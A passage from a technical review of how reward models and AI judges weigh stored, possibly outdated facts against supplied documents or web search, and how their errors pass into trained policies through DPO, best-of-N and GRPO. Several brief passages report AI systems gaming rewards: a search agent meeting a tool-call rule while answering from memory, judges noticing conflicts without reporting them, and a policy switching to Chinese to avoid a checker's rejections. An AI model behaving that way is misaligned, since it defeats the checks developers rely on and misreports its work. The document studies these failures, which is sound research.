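Xu and colleagues describe the loss from removing the question as relatively minor. The Skywork model lost only 0.4 points, but choosing the best solution had added just 2.1 points, so about a fifth of the benefit disappeared. The two Llama models lost 29% and 23% of the benefit. All three kept most of it without seeing the question, perhaps because a maths solution usually repeats enough of the problem to identify it.

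The reward models still responded to the question, however. When the researchers replaced it with a question from another problem, the Llama models chose slightly worse solutions than no selection would have given. Changing the numbers in a question also affected the scores much more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

A knowledge conflict resembles the changed numbers more than the missing question, because in both cases the prompt contradicts the answer. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that a population table would lower the score of "China". However, a maths solution can be checked against the numbers in the question, while for "China" the reward model may also have a stored fact that supports the answer.

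### Features of the answer alone

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a general-purpose reward model uses the prompt. They took pairs of answers from the model's training data, replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset, and recalculated the difference between the two scores. On average, the difference stayed close to its original value, which suggests the model made little use of the prompt.

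Preference training can produce a reward model whose scores depend little on the prompt, because most pairs of answers appear with only one prompt. The model can reduce its training loss by learning which answer in each pair is better, without learning how the prompt affects that. Replacing the prompt with a random one is a harsh test, since neither answer fits the new prompt but one may still be better written, which is a reasonable basis for preferring it.

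Mao and colleagues split the difference between two answers' scores into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part. They choose the prompt-free part so that the prompt-related part favours neither answer on average, meaning that σ(prompt-related part) averages one half over the relevant prompts.

Suppose "India" scores 2 points higher than "China" when the question is about 2026 and 2 points lower when it is about 2015. If the two questions count equally, the prompt-free part of the preference is 0, so the preference depends entirely on the prompt. If "China" instead scores 2 points higher both times, the prompt-free part is 2 points in favour of "China" and the prompt-related part is 0.

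Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) earlier gave a causal account of how such preferences arise, in *RRM*. A person's choice depends on S, how much better one answer meets the needs of the prompt. In the training data, that choice may also be linked to A, a difference between the answers that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock phrase. If 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a model can be right 80% of the time just by counting tokens.

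When S and A always rise and fall together, more data of the same kind cannot separate their effects. For example, a model might prefer the first answer with probability σ(b·S + d·A), where S depends on the prompt, A depends only on the answers, and b and d are learned weights. If A always equals S, then b = 2 and d = 0 give exactly the same predictions as b = 0 and d = 2, so training cannot distinguish a model that reads the prompt from one that responds only to features of the answer.

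To counter this, Liu and colleagues added training examples with answers borrowed from other prompts. In these examples, an answer to the actual prompt beats a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers tie, so an off-topic answer no longer wins by being long. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, though accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of about a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model trained on the extra examples was less likely than the ordinary one to choose answers just because they began with that phrase.

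A reward model could rely on agreement with a stored fact as it can rely on length, because it can check either without reading the document. The extra examples, which teach it to reject off-topic answers, would probably not help with outdated facts. "India" and "China" are both on-topic answers to a question about population, so these examples would not teach a reward model to consult the table.

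A newer method has the same limitation. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer, and used its error as an extra signal in reward training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder distinguished original answers from versions rewritten in another style up to 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones. It would presumably reconstruct the question about equally well from "India has the most people" and "China has the most people".

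Recent reward models still respond to features of the answer alone, such as its length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader on *RewardBench 2*. The oldest favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. When correct answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. If a fact has changed, a policy that finds a document contradicting its memory may hedge, and the hedge could lower the up-to-date answer's score even if the document supports it.

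### Contextual preference gain

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured how much added evidence changes a preference, using models that describe images. Each example had an image, a question, an accurate caption and two answers, one of which mentioned something that was not in the image. Contextual preference gain, or CPG, is the lead of the better answer over the worse one with the caption, minus its lead without the caption:

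CPG = [r(x, better) − r(x, worse)] − [r(x′, better) − r(x′, worse)]

Here r is DPO's implicit reward, x contains the image, question and caption, and x′ is x without the caption. For a changed fact, CPG would be the margin with evidence minus the margin without it.

The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model using DPO and two variants of it. CPG clustered near zero for all three methods on 2,000 of the training examples. In a comparison of several models, those with higher CPG hallucinated fewer objects.

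"Context blindness", Ko and colleagues' term for the near-zero result, is stronger than the measurement supports, because an implicit reward reflects only what preference training changed, and so does CPG. Suppose adding the caption multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 20, both before and after training. CPG is then zero, even though the model relies heavily on the caption. If training doubled that factor to 40, CPG would rise by only β log 2, or about 0.07 with the β of 0.1 that the researchers used.

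The image also stayed in the prompt when the caption was removed. The caption agreed with the image, so it may have given the model little extra information.

The result suggests that DPO did little to strengthen the use of the caption. DPO's loss depends on how far the better answer leads the worse one for a fixed prompt, and Ko and colleagues point out that this loss can fall to zero even if the caption contributes nothing. They added one term to the loss that rewards a higher CPG and another that keeps the better answer ahead when the caption is missing. Together, these terms reduced the share of Qwen2-VL's responses with invented objects from 2.5% to 1.6% on one benchmark. With only the CPG term, the share rose to 3.5%, so raising CPG alone does not reliably reduce errors.

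The argument about DPO's loss also applies to text, but the evidence for text is limited. In their text-only experiment, Ko and colleagues removed the whole question rather than a supporting document. The length-adjusted win rate on a general test of instruction following rose from 24.1% to 25.9%, but they did not report CPG. Measuring CPG in a scalar reward model would be more informative, because the model's score involves no comparison with a reference model. A change near zero would therefore mean that the document had little effect on the preference.

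### What ordinary preference pairs teach about evidence

The instruction-tuning results of Goyal and colleagues raised the possibility that reward models learn to ignore documents that mostly repeat what they already know. In Liu and colleagues' terms, such a document coincides with the stored fact as S coincides with A, so the model cannot learn from the training pairs which of the two to follow when they disagree. This idea is still untested, since none of the experiments above varied how often a document contradicts a stored fact.

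Training may give a reward model little incentive to use the documents in its prompts. Suppose the document always supports the preferred answer, while the model's memory supports it in 99% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 1%. A model that scores both answers in every pair equally has an average Bradley-Terry loss of log 2, or 0.693. Relying only on memory can reduce the loss to 0.056, and reading the documents can bring it close to zero. Memory alone therefore achieves 92% of the possible improvement. If memory and the document conflicted in 10% of pairs, memory alone would achieve only 53%, and reading the documents would reduce the loss much more.

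Real preference data could weaken the incentive further. The people comparing answers may not have read the document, or may hold the outdated belief themselves. If they chose "China" in half of the conflicting pairs, those pairs would not train the reward model to favour the document over its stored knowledge.

Stored facts may not always determine the score, though. A reward model also inherits its base model's ability to read, and language models often follow a passage that contradicts their stored knowledge. Preference training may leave this habit intact even if the preference pairs do little to teach it. Whether the score reflects an outdated fact or the passage that contradicts it could then depend on how firmly the base model had learned the fact.

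Developers could give the reward model a stronger incentive to use the table by training it on the same question and two answers twice, once with a table that puts India first and once with an altered table that puts China first, and switching the preferred answer to match. The model could not then predict both preferences from the answers alone, even by checking them against a stored fact. However, such pairs would also train it to follow the altered table.

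## Reward models trained with documents or allowed to search

Coman and colleagues trained reward models on pairs somewhat like these. Each pair came with documents that supported the preferred answer, but they never altered the documents to favor the other answer. Other researchers have let reward models search for evidence. Most of these experiments measured only how well a reward model chooses between answers, and none singled out facts that had changed since the model was trained.

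### Building preference pairs from documents

Coman and colleagues' method, RAGferee, starts from MS MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 search queries. Each query has ten short web passages, with labels for the ones that help to answer it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers look for the full web document behind each helpful passage. If any of these documents is missing, they class the query as unanswerable, even though other documents on the subject may remain.
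2. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, sorts the queries by topic, difficulty, popularity and how often the answer changes. The researchers draw a balanced sample of 50,000, a tenth of them unanswerable.
3. Open models from several developers answer each query from its documents.
4. DeepSeek-V3 labels each answer for whether it addresses the query and whether the documents support it. The researchers then pair good answers with bad ones.

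Coman and colleagues trained four scalar reward models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, on 4,000 pairs of answers. For an unanswerable query, a refusal is preferred to an attempt to answer. For an answerable query, the rejected answer either misses the point or makes claims that the documents do not support. The researchers suggest that a model may have written the unsupported answers from memory, but they did not check this, and some of those answers could be misreadings of the documents.

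The largest model scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. Skywork 27B, the best existing scalar model tested, scored 59.7% after training on 80,000 general preference pairs. Almost half of the gain came from justified refusals, and about a quarter came from preferring the more concise answer to a question. Only a fifth came from faithfulness to the text, the skill closest to handling a knowledge conflict.

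When the researchers trained the same model without documents, its score fell from about 75% to 57%. The three smaller models lost 16 to 20 points, which put all four in the range of ordinary reward models. The models evidently did not learn to judge answers against a text from preference pairs alone.

However, when the researchers removed the documents from training, they also stopped using the label for document support to choose the pairs, so the rejected answers were different. Keeping the same pairs and deleting only the documents would have isolated the effect of the documents.

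The comparison also doesn't show whether a RAGferee model would follow a document that contradicts a stored fact, because the documents may mostly repeat what the base model already learned. DeepSeek-V3's labels for how often an answer changes could help find cases where the two conflict.

### Taking the documents away

Coman and colleagues also tested eight scalar models on RAG-RewardBench with and without its documents. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right.

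| Reward model | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Skywork 8B | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| Skywork 27B | 74.1 | 70.0 |
| RAGferee 7B | 59.2 | 67.1 |
| RAGferee 12B | 60.5 | 63.3 |
| RAGferee 14B | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| RAGferee 24B | 61.5 | 67.9 |

Without the documents, the four general models kept about four fifths of their advantage over chance. Stored facts or a preference for better-written answers could explain this. Either way, a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model uses the documents.

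Including the documents lowered the RAGferee models' scores. Coman and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose artificial data may contain irrelevant documents. Another possible cause is the benchmark's conflict subset, in which the documents include falsehoods and the model should still prefer the true answer. A model trained to prefer supported answers could easily choose the false one there. The subset has 184 of the 1,485 pairs, so to explain the 24B model's whole loss, it would have to switch from right to wrong on about 95 of them. The overall scores don't show whether this happened. If the conflict subset is the cause, training with documents has made these models follow text more closely without making them better at recognising bad text.

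### Earlier and later uses of the same idea

Before RAGferee, developers had already given reward models text to check answers against. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images. Their reward model, built from the same kind of model as the policy, sometimes failed to notice when the policy described things that were not in the image. They therefore added text to the reward model's prompt during both training and use. The text was five captions for most images and three written explanations of the right answer for some questions.

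The policy trained with this method, called Fact-RLHF, scored 2.1 on a 96-question hallucination test, compared with 1.8 for a policy trained with a reward model of the same size but without the added text. Fact-RLHF also penalised long answers and wrong multiple-choice options, so the captions may explain only part of the improvement. The experiment evaluated a trained policy, but it did not test outdated facts, because the captions described visible images. The original problem could well recur with outdated facts, since a reward model and a policy built from the same base model are likely to share them.

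Franzone, Noël and colleagues built preference pairs from sets of legal questions and used DPO to train open judges with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters (*Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*). The trained judges scored up to 25.5 points higher than general-purpose ones, and the gains were clearest when the retrieved text was insufficient. As with RAGferee, training seems to help most with recognising when the text lacks an answer. A changed fact poses the opposite problem, because the document contains the answer but the reward model has a conflicting one in memory.

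### How a reward model searches before it scores

A reward model that only receives documents depends on whoever retrieved them. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) introduced Themis, an early reward model that could call tools for itself. It scores one answer at a time in five stages:

1. It writes a thought about whether it needs a tool.
2. It writes the call, such as a search query.
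3. It receives the result.
4. It writes a rationale that draws the evidence together.
5. An added layer turns all of this into a single number.

Themis is a scalar reward model that writes tool calls and rationales before it scores an answer. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4 write this text for thousands of answers, while people ran the tools. They then trained Themis to predict the text as well as to minimize the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares Themis with a reward model built from the same 7-billion-parameter base but without tools. It shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right after training on all the tools together.

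| Tool the question called for | No tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Weather | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Calculator | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Code interpreter | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Translator | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google search | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Several tools | 81.3 | 99.3 |

Tools raised Themis's average accuracy from 75.6% to 93.3%, but hardly any of that gain came from looking up facts in text. Wikipedia added less than a percentage point, and Google search lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to messy data, much of it from Reddit. When they trained a separate model on the Google questions alone, search raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.1%. Tools that return one exact value, such as a date or a temperature, seem much easier for a reward model to use than pages it has to interpret.

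Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis follows the results it receives. They took cases it had judged correctly and altered the tool's output. In one, a weather service had reported sun in New York on a day in June 2023, which matched the answer, and they changed the report to rain. Themis should then have marked the answer down. Its accuracy on the altered cases fell only marginally, which is good evidence that it uses the results. But the base model could hardly have memorised that day's weather, so Themis had no stored fact to override.

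### Training a judge to search

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to search while comparing two long answers. The judge reasons briefly, writes a query for Wikipedia, arXiv or the medical database PubMed, reads what comes back and repeats the process if necessary. It then names the better answer. The training signal is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

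R_EM is 1 if the judge picks the better answer and 0 otherwise. R_tool is 1 if the judge chose a suitable tool and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is 0.5, and sign(R_EM) is 1 only when R_EM is above 0. The reward is therefore 1.5 for a correct verdict with a suitable tool, 1 for a correct verdict without one, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the judge decide each pair five times and compares each reward with the group's average. If the judge is right all five times but searches only once, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, averaging 1.1. Training then makes the attempt with the search more likely and the other four less likely, even though they were also correct. Without the R_tool term, all five rewards would equal 1 and training would not favour searching.

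When Hu and colleagues tested that version, the judge stopped using its tools and became less accurate, a pattern they call lazy searching. When they rewarded tool use even after wrong verdicts, the judge searched too much. The formula avoids both problems, but it rewards the judge for choosing the right tool, not for writing a good query or using what it finds.

The researchers built about 27,000 training pairs by having a language model write a question from a document and then answer it twice, with the document for the preferred answer and without it for the rejected one. Because every rejected answer came from a model's memory, these pairs are closer to knowledge conflicts than RAGferee's pairs are. The table shows average accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, where guessing would give 50%.

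| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| 7B judges trained on the 27,000 pairs | 68.0 | 91.3 |

The last row is the strongest evidence that search helps. It compares OpenReward with RM-R1, a judge that reasons without tools, after further training on the same data. The two began from the same base model but had different training histories, so search may not account for the whole 23-point difference.

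The pairs also favour search in ways that real questions might not. The researchers wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and medical texts, and the judge searches collections of the same kinds, so it may often find the document used to write the preferred answer. The labels also depend on the assumption that an answer written with the document is better. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 without search preferred the answer written from memory 67% of the time, and Gemini did so 64% of the time. Those answers may have been more fluent, or some may really have been better.

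Some rejected answers are also recognizable from their wording. One opens with a statement that the provided information does not cover the subject and that the answer will rely on the model's own knowledge. A judge could learn to reject such answers without checking any facts, although RM-R1 had the same opportunity and reached only 68%.

On two general benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, hardly better than the 78.1% for RRM-7B, a reasoning reward model that cannot search, though RRM-7B needed 420,000 training examples. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that gather evidence or run checks, using three preference benchmarks, and also found uneven gains. For many pairs in such benchmarks, the better response probably does not depend on a fact that a search could settle.

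### Web search and code execution by domain

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues added tools to existing judges without training the judges. A language model first decides which tools suit the two answers being compared. For factual text, the system splits each answer into separate claims and searches the web for each one. For programs and maths, it runs code. The model then reads the results and chooses an answer. If no tool seems useful, the original judge decides.

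The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the correct label. The "Simple" prompt just asks which answer is better. The "Detailed" prompt, from the ArenaHard benchmark, also tells the judge to write its own answer first.

| Task | Prompt for GPT-4o | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78 | 80 |
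| RewardMATH problems | Simple | 75 | 93 |
| RewardMATH problems | Detailed | 88 | 93 |

The tools helped most with competition programming, where they raised the ArenaHard judge from 38% to 72%. Without tools, all the judges did worse than chance there, apparently because they preferred the style of the incorrect programs, which GPT-4 had written.

Tools did not help everywhere. On a set of 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, accuracy with tools was about 56%, and the detailed prompt did better without them. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right about 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. They made little difference in general chat, where the system usually fell back on the original judge.

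The two rows on long factual answers are the most relevant to changed facts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose 15 points when it wrote its own answer first, almost as much as when it searched the web. Search then added only 2 more points, or about two of the 100 pairs. The researchers had made the wrong answers by inserting one to three false names, dates or numbers into otherwise good text, and GPT-4o could evidently catch many of these from memory. The same prompt could do harm on a question whose answer had changed, because a judge with outdated memory would write "China" as its own answer and then compare "India" with it.

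Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o OpenAI's standard search and code tools without the other steps in their system, and it did no better than without tools. They examined 30 errors that their full system made on general tasks when it used a tool. In 9 of them it had chosen the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong with or without tools. They could not get Themis above chance on any of their datasets, though they say their setup may have been at fault. These results are for older models, and developers now train many models to search, so current judges may need less guidance.

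### Where memory can still decide the score

A reward model that can search must decide whether to search, what to search for, and how much to trust the results. Suppose a reward model has learned the outdated claim that China is the most populous country. It searches on 80% of such questions, finds a current page in 90% of those searches, and follows that page 90% of the time. The current answer then wins in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of cases. If the model relies on its stored knowledge in the rest, the outdated answer still wins about 35% of the time, compared with 100% without search.

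You et al. describe search as a way to obtain facts missing from a judge model's stored knowledge. Outdated facts are harder to handle because the judge already has an answer, so there is no obvious trigger for a search. Elbadry et al. found that existing methods for detecting uncertainty identified changed facts about as well as chance, so a rule such as "search when unsure" would probably miss many of them. The system built by Findeis et al. avoids this problem by basing the decision on the type of text rather than the judge's confidence. It fell back on the original judge only 2.2% of the time on the long factual answers.

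A model that is required to search can still ignore the results. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, covers an agent that answers questions by searching the web and earns a reward only if it makes at least two successful tool calls. Its developers note that this rule confirms that the calls ran, but not that the answer depends on them. The agent can still answer from memory after two incidental searches, so they check its records for such cases. This agent is a policy, not a reward model, but OpenReward's bonus for choosing a suitable tool also doesn't confirm that the judgment depends on the tool's output.

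None of these studies measured how a reward model's stored beliefs affect its search queries. One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows how little a query may test. The judge compared two accounts of foreign influences on Romanian culture and searched for "foreign influences on Romanian culture". The results agreed in general with one account, and the judge chose it because it was more detailed. The researchers count this as a success, but the search didn't check any specific claim on which the two accounts differed.

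Findeis and colleagues' fact checker takes its claims from the answers, so the judge's stored knowledge has less influence. But it has a different weakness when facts change. A search for evidence that China has the most people can return thousands of old pages that support this, while a search about India returns recent ones. The checker might then mark both claims as supported, leaving the language model to choose between them without help.

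The collection a model searches can also be outdated. OpenReward's Wikipedia index dates from 2018, when China was still the most populous country, so a search there would confirm the outdated answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward based on a stored copy of the web can certify an answer that was correct when the copy was made but no longer is. It describes OpenWebRL, a system that checks against the live web instead. A live search can still return old pages, so the reward model also needs to compare dates.

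Judges can rely too much on either stored knowledge or supplied evidence. Lee and colleagues' judges often overruled a reference answer that contradicted their knowledge, whereas the judges in Shah and colleagues' test missed that some internet standards had been replaced because an incomplete record listed them as still in force. When Shah and colleagues presented the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the replaced standards that the record had made them miss.

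Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a way to report that the record conflicted with the other evidence. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 replacements missing from the record, and the other three judges used it rarely or never. A judge may therefore detect a conflict without reporting it, which makes such errors hard for a developer to find.

Finding the relevant evidence does not ensure that a judge will use it, even if the judge writes it down. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could return a verdict such as "mixed" but chose one side when the evidence pointed both ways. The judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before deciding. In most cases where a judge wrongly chose a side, its own list included evidence against that choice, although for two open-weight judges this happened in only 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. The experiment does not show whether memory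 caused the wrong verdicts.

Search can also replace good stored knowledge with worse information. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated statistics about subjects such as pay and health, and could search up to five times per question. Their estimates were worse overall with search, and the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. It fell from 5.5 to 2.6 for GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, though the change was not statistically significant. The models were estimating numbers rather than judging answers, but a developer who adds search to fix a few outdated facts should still check whether it makes correct verdicts wrong.

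### The cost of searching during training

Searching also increases the computation needed for each score. In Findeis and colleagues' experiments, the steps involving tools used most of the computation. Their fact checker makes up to three searches per claim by default, so comparing two answers with 20 claims each could take 120 searches. Training a policy can require a very large number of these comparisons.

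Some developers therefore let the policy search and give the judge a smaller task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on difficult web-search questions, each with a reference answer. An answer that matches the reference exactly earns a reward of 1. A program rejects non-matching answers that are too long, and a judge decides whether the remaining ones mean the same as the reference. The judge can do this without searching, but the reward can be wrong if the reference is out of date.

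A developer without a reference answer could search once per question and show the reward model the same results for every answer. This would require fewer searches and make the scores easier to compare. Themis searches separately for each answer, so it might score "India" after reading a current table and "China" after reading an old almanac. The reward margin would then partly reflect which pages the two searches happened to return.

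## How a reward model's preference for outdated answers reaches the trained model

A reward model that scores the outdated answer "China" above "India" causes harm only when a developer uses the score. The amount of harm depends on the training method as well as the reward margin, because some methods strongly reinforce even a tiny preference.

### Training with a penalty for drift

When training carries a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting policy, Rafailov and colleagues' formula gives the policy that training aims for. Dividing the formula for "India" by the formula for "China" cancels the term Z(x) and leaves

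odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward margin / β)

where the odds are the probability of "India" divided by the probability of "China".

Suppose the policy initially answers "India" 80% of the time and "China" 20% of the time, odds of 4 to 1. With a reward margin of −0.2 and a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(−2), or 0.135. The new odds are 0.54, so the policy gives the current answer, "India", only about 35% of the time. A policy that started at 95% would fall to 72%.

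If the reward model has a document in its prompt during training, the formula uses the margin with evidence. The next table applies the formula to the three imaginary reward models from the first section, again for a policy that starts at 80%.

| Imaginary reward model | Margin with evidence | Share of "India" with β = 1 | Share of "India" with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence | −2.0 | 35% | about 0% |
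| Moves, but not far enough | −0.5 | 71% | 3% |
| Follows the evidence | +2.0 | 97% | about 100% |

A document that moves the margin from −2.0 to −0.5 prevents most of the damage under the stronger penalty but almost none under the weaker one, because a margin of −0.5 is still five times the weaker penalty's β in magnitude.

The formula describes the end point of training, and real runs stop well short of it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of 0 and 1, with a β of 0.001 for one of its models. With those values, the formula would multiply the odds by exp(1000). Training was stopped if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. So the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. It also treats each question separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every question.

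### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N sampling has no penalty, and the size of the margin doesn't affect it. If the reward model always picks an outdated answer when there is one, it picks a current answer only when all N answers are current. For the policy that starts at 80%, the chance of that is 0.8^N, or 41% for N = 4 and 3% for N = 16. Drawing more answers usually improves the result, but here it makes an outdated answer more likely to be picked.

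The policy changes only if the developer trains it on the selected answers. If it learned to match them exactly, it would drop from 80% to 41% after one round with N = 4, and to 3% after a second.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* suggests that a starting share of 80% is about right for recent changes. Without documents, accuracy on recently reversed facts was 61% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. But these are shares of questions, not of repeated answers to one question. A model could reach 80% by always giving the current answer to four questions out of five and always giving the outdated answer to the fifth. Best-of-N would then change nothing, because every sample for a given question would contain the same answer. The calculations here apply to questions that the policy sometimes answers with the current fact and sometimes with the outdated one.

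### Group-relative policy optimization

GRPO, which Hu and colleagues used to train a judge, is also a common way to train policies. Within a group of answers to one question, it turns each answer's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

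In a group of eight answers, six might say "India" and two "China". If the reward model gives 1 to the outdated answer, "China", and 0 to "India", the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each "India" answer then has an advantage of −0.58 and each "China" answer has +1.73. If only one of the eight had said "China", its advantage would have been +2.65, so an outdated answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare.

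Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages independent of the margin's size. If "India" scored 1.00 and "China" 1.01, the advantages would still be −0.58 and +1.73. A document that moved the margin from −2.0 to −0.5 would therefore not change them, in contrast to the table above. In practice, differences in length and style add to the spread of scores in a group, so a very small margin would have less influence. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, which makes the advantages proportional to the margin again.

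A policy that starts out answering "India" 80% of the time will produce at least one outdated answer in 83% of its groups of eight. As the outdated answer becomes more common, nearly every group contains both answers, until all eight are "China" and the training signal disappears. The mistake is then hard to undo, because if "India" has fallen to one answer in a thousand, even a developer who switches to a perfect reward model will see it in fewer than 1% of groups.

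In the other case, the judge rejects both "India" and "China", as GPT-4o often rejected both answers when Lee and colleagues swapped the reference at random. Every reward is then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing about the question from that group. It also learns nothing from a group in which every answer succeeds, because the advantages are again 0. *Supersede* (2026) trained a small model to keep track of facts that change during a conversation, such as which make of car a user drives. The run stopped automatically after 174 steps because ten batches in a row contained only successes.

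Most judges are less consistent than that. Suppose a judge accepts one of the six "India" answers and rejects the other five along with both "China" answers. The accepted answer has an advantage of +2.65, and each rejected answer has −0.38. The "India" answers then total +0.76 and the "China" answers −0.76. If the judge had accepted all six "India" answers, the totals would have been +3.46 and −3.46. Wrongly rejecting current answers therefore weakens the push toward them, while accepting the outdated answer in their place reverses it.

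### What is known about errors in rewards

Researchers have studied these two errors mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program or a model checks each answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of how such checkers go wrong. They summarise a checker by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is J times the difference a perfect checker would give. In theory, the policy learns more slowly when J is between 0 and 1, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative.

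An average of this kind can hide errors on outdated facts. Suppose a judge is right about every question except the 2% whose answers have changed, where it accepts the outdated answer and rejects the current one. J is then 0.96 over all questions, which looks harmless, but −1 for the changed facts alone.

Some of the reassuring results in the review depend on the same averaging. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Mathematical methods carry over from one problem to another, so the correctly rewarded questions could make up for the reversed ones. But a policy will not learn that India has overtaken China in population from any number of correctly rewarded questions about rivers or composers.

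Wrong labels taken from the policy's own mistakes are a closer comparison, since the policy usually already tends to give the outdated answer. These labels lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. Methods that correct for a known error rate failed, even when the researchers supplied the true rate, and the only remedy that worked was checking the labels again.

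Evidence from cases where checkers rejected correct answers mostly supports the milder picture from the GRPO example. Correcting a rule-based checker's wrong rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. But learning stalled when the rejections covered a whole subject area. Policies also learned to avoid the rejections, and one began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

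Asking several judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. The review's evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Which errors spread to other questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested whether an error about one fact spreads to other facts. They ran 814 training runs using GRPO with groups of eight. Their two main policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered trivia questions without documents. An answer the judge accepted earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

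When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy learned to give that answer to that question, but this had little effect on its answers to new questions. Judges rewarded wrong answers from the policy they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones, so about 9% of the effect carried over. In a cleaner test, the researchers built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance.

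This evidence suggests that rewarding "China" would teach the policy to say "China" when asked about population but would barely change its other answers. Likewise, when an answer key or a much stronger judge graded the training answers, the grader's knowledge added only about one correct answer per hundred new questions. A reward model with perfectly current knowledge would therefore do little to update facts that the training questions don't cover.

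Rejections spread much further. One judge tended to reject answers about former states such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Of the 750 training questions, the Llama policy correctly answered 12 about the capitals of such states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had previously named correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states.

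Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by setting the 12 verdicts by hand. They used a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. When they accepted all 12 answers, the policy refused 5% of the questions about former capitals that it was able to answer, and when they rejected all 12, it refused 90%. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", policies trained with strict judges gave the right capital for at least 90% of the questions they had refused, so training had not erased this knowledge. A majority vote of five judges led to nearly the same refusals, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

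The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right as the capital of the Roman Republic. It was neither outdated nor badly informed, but 96% fell below its threshold. The researchers had raised that threshold above 98% because, with an ordinary threshold, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to say "I don't know".

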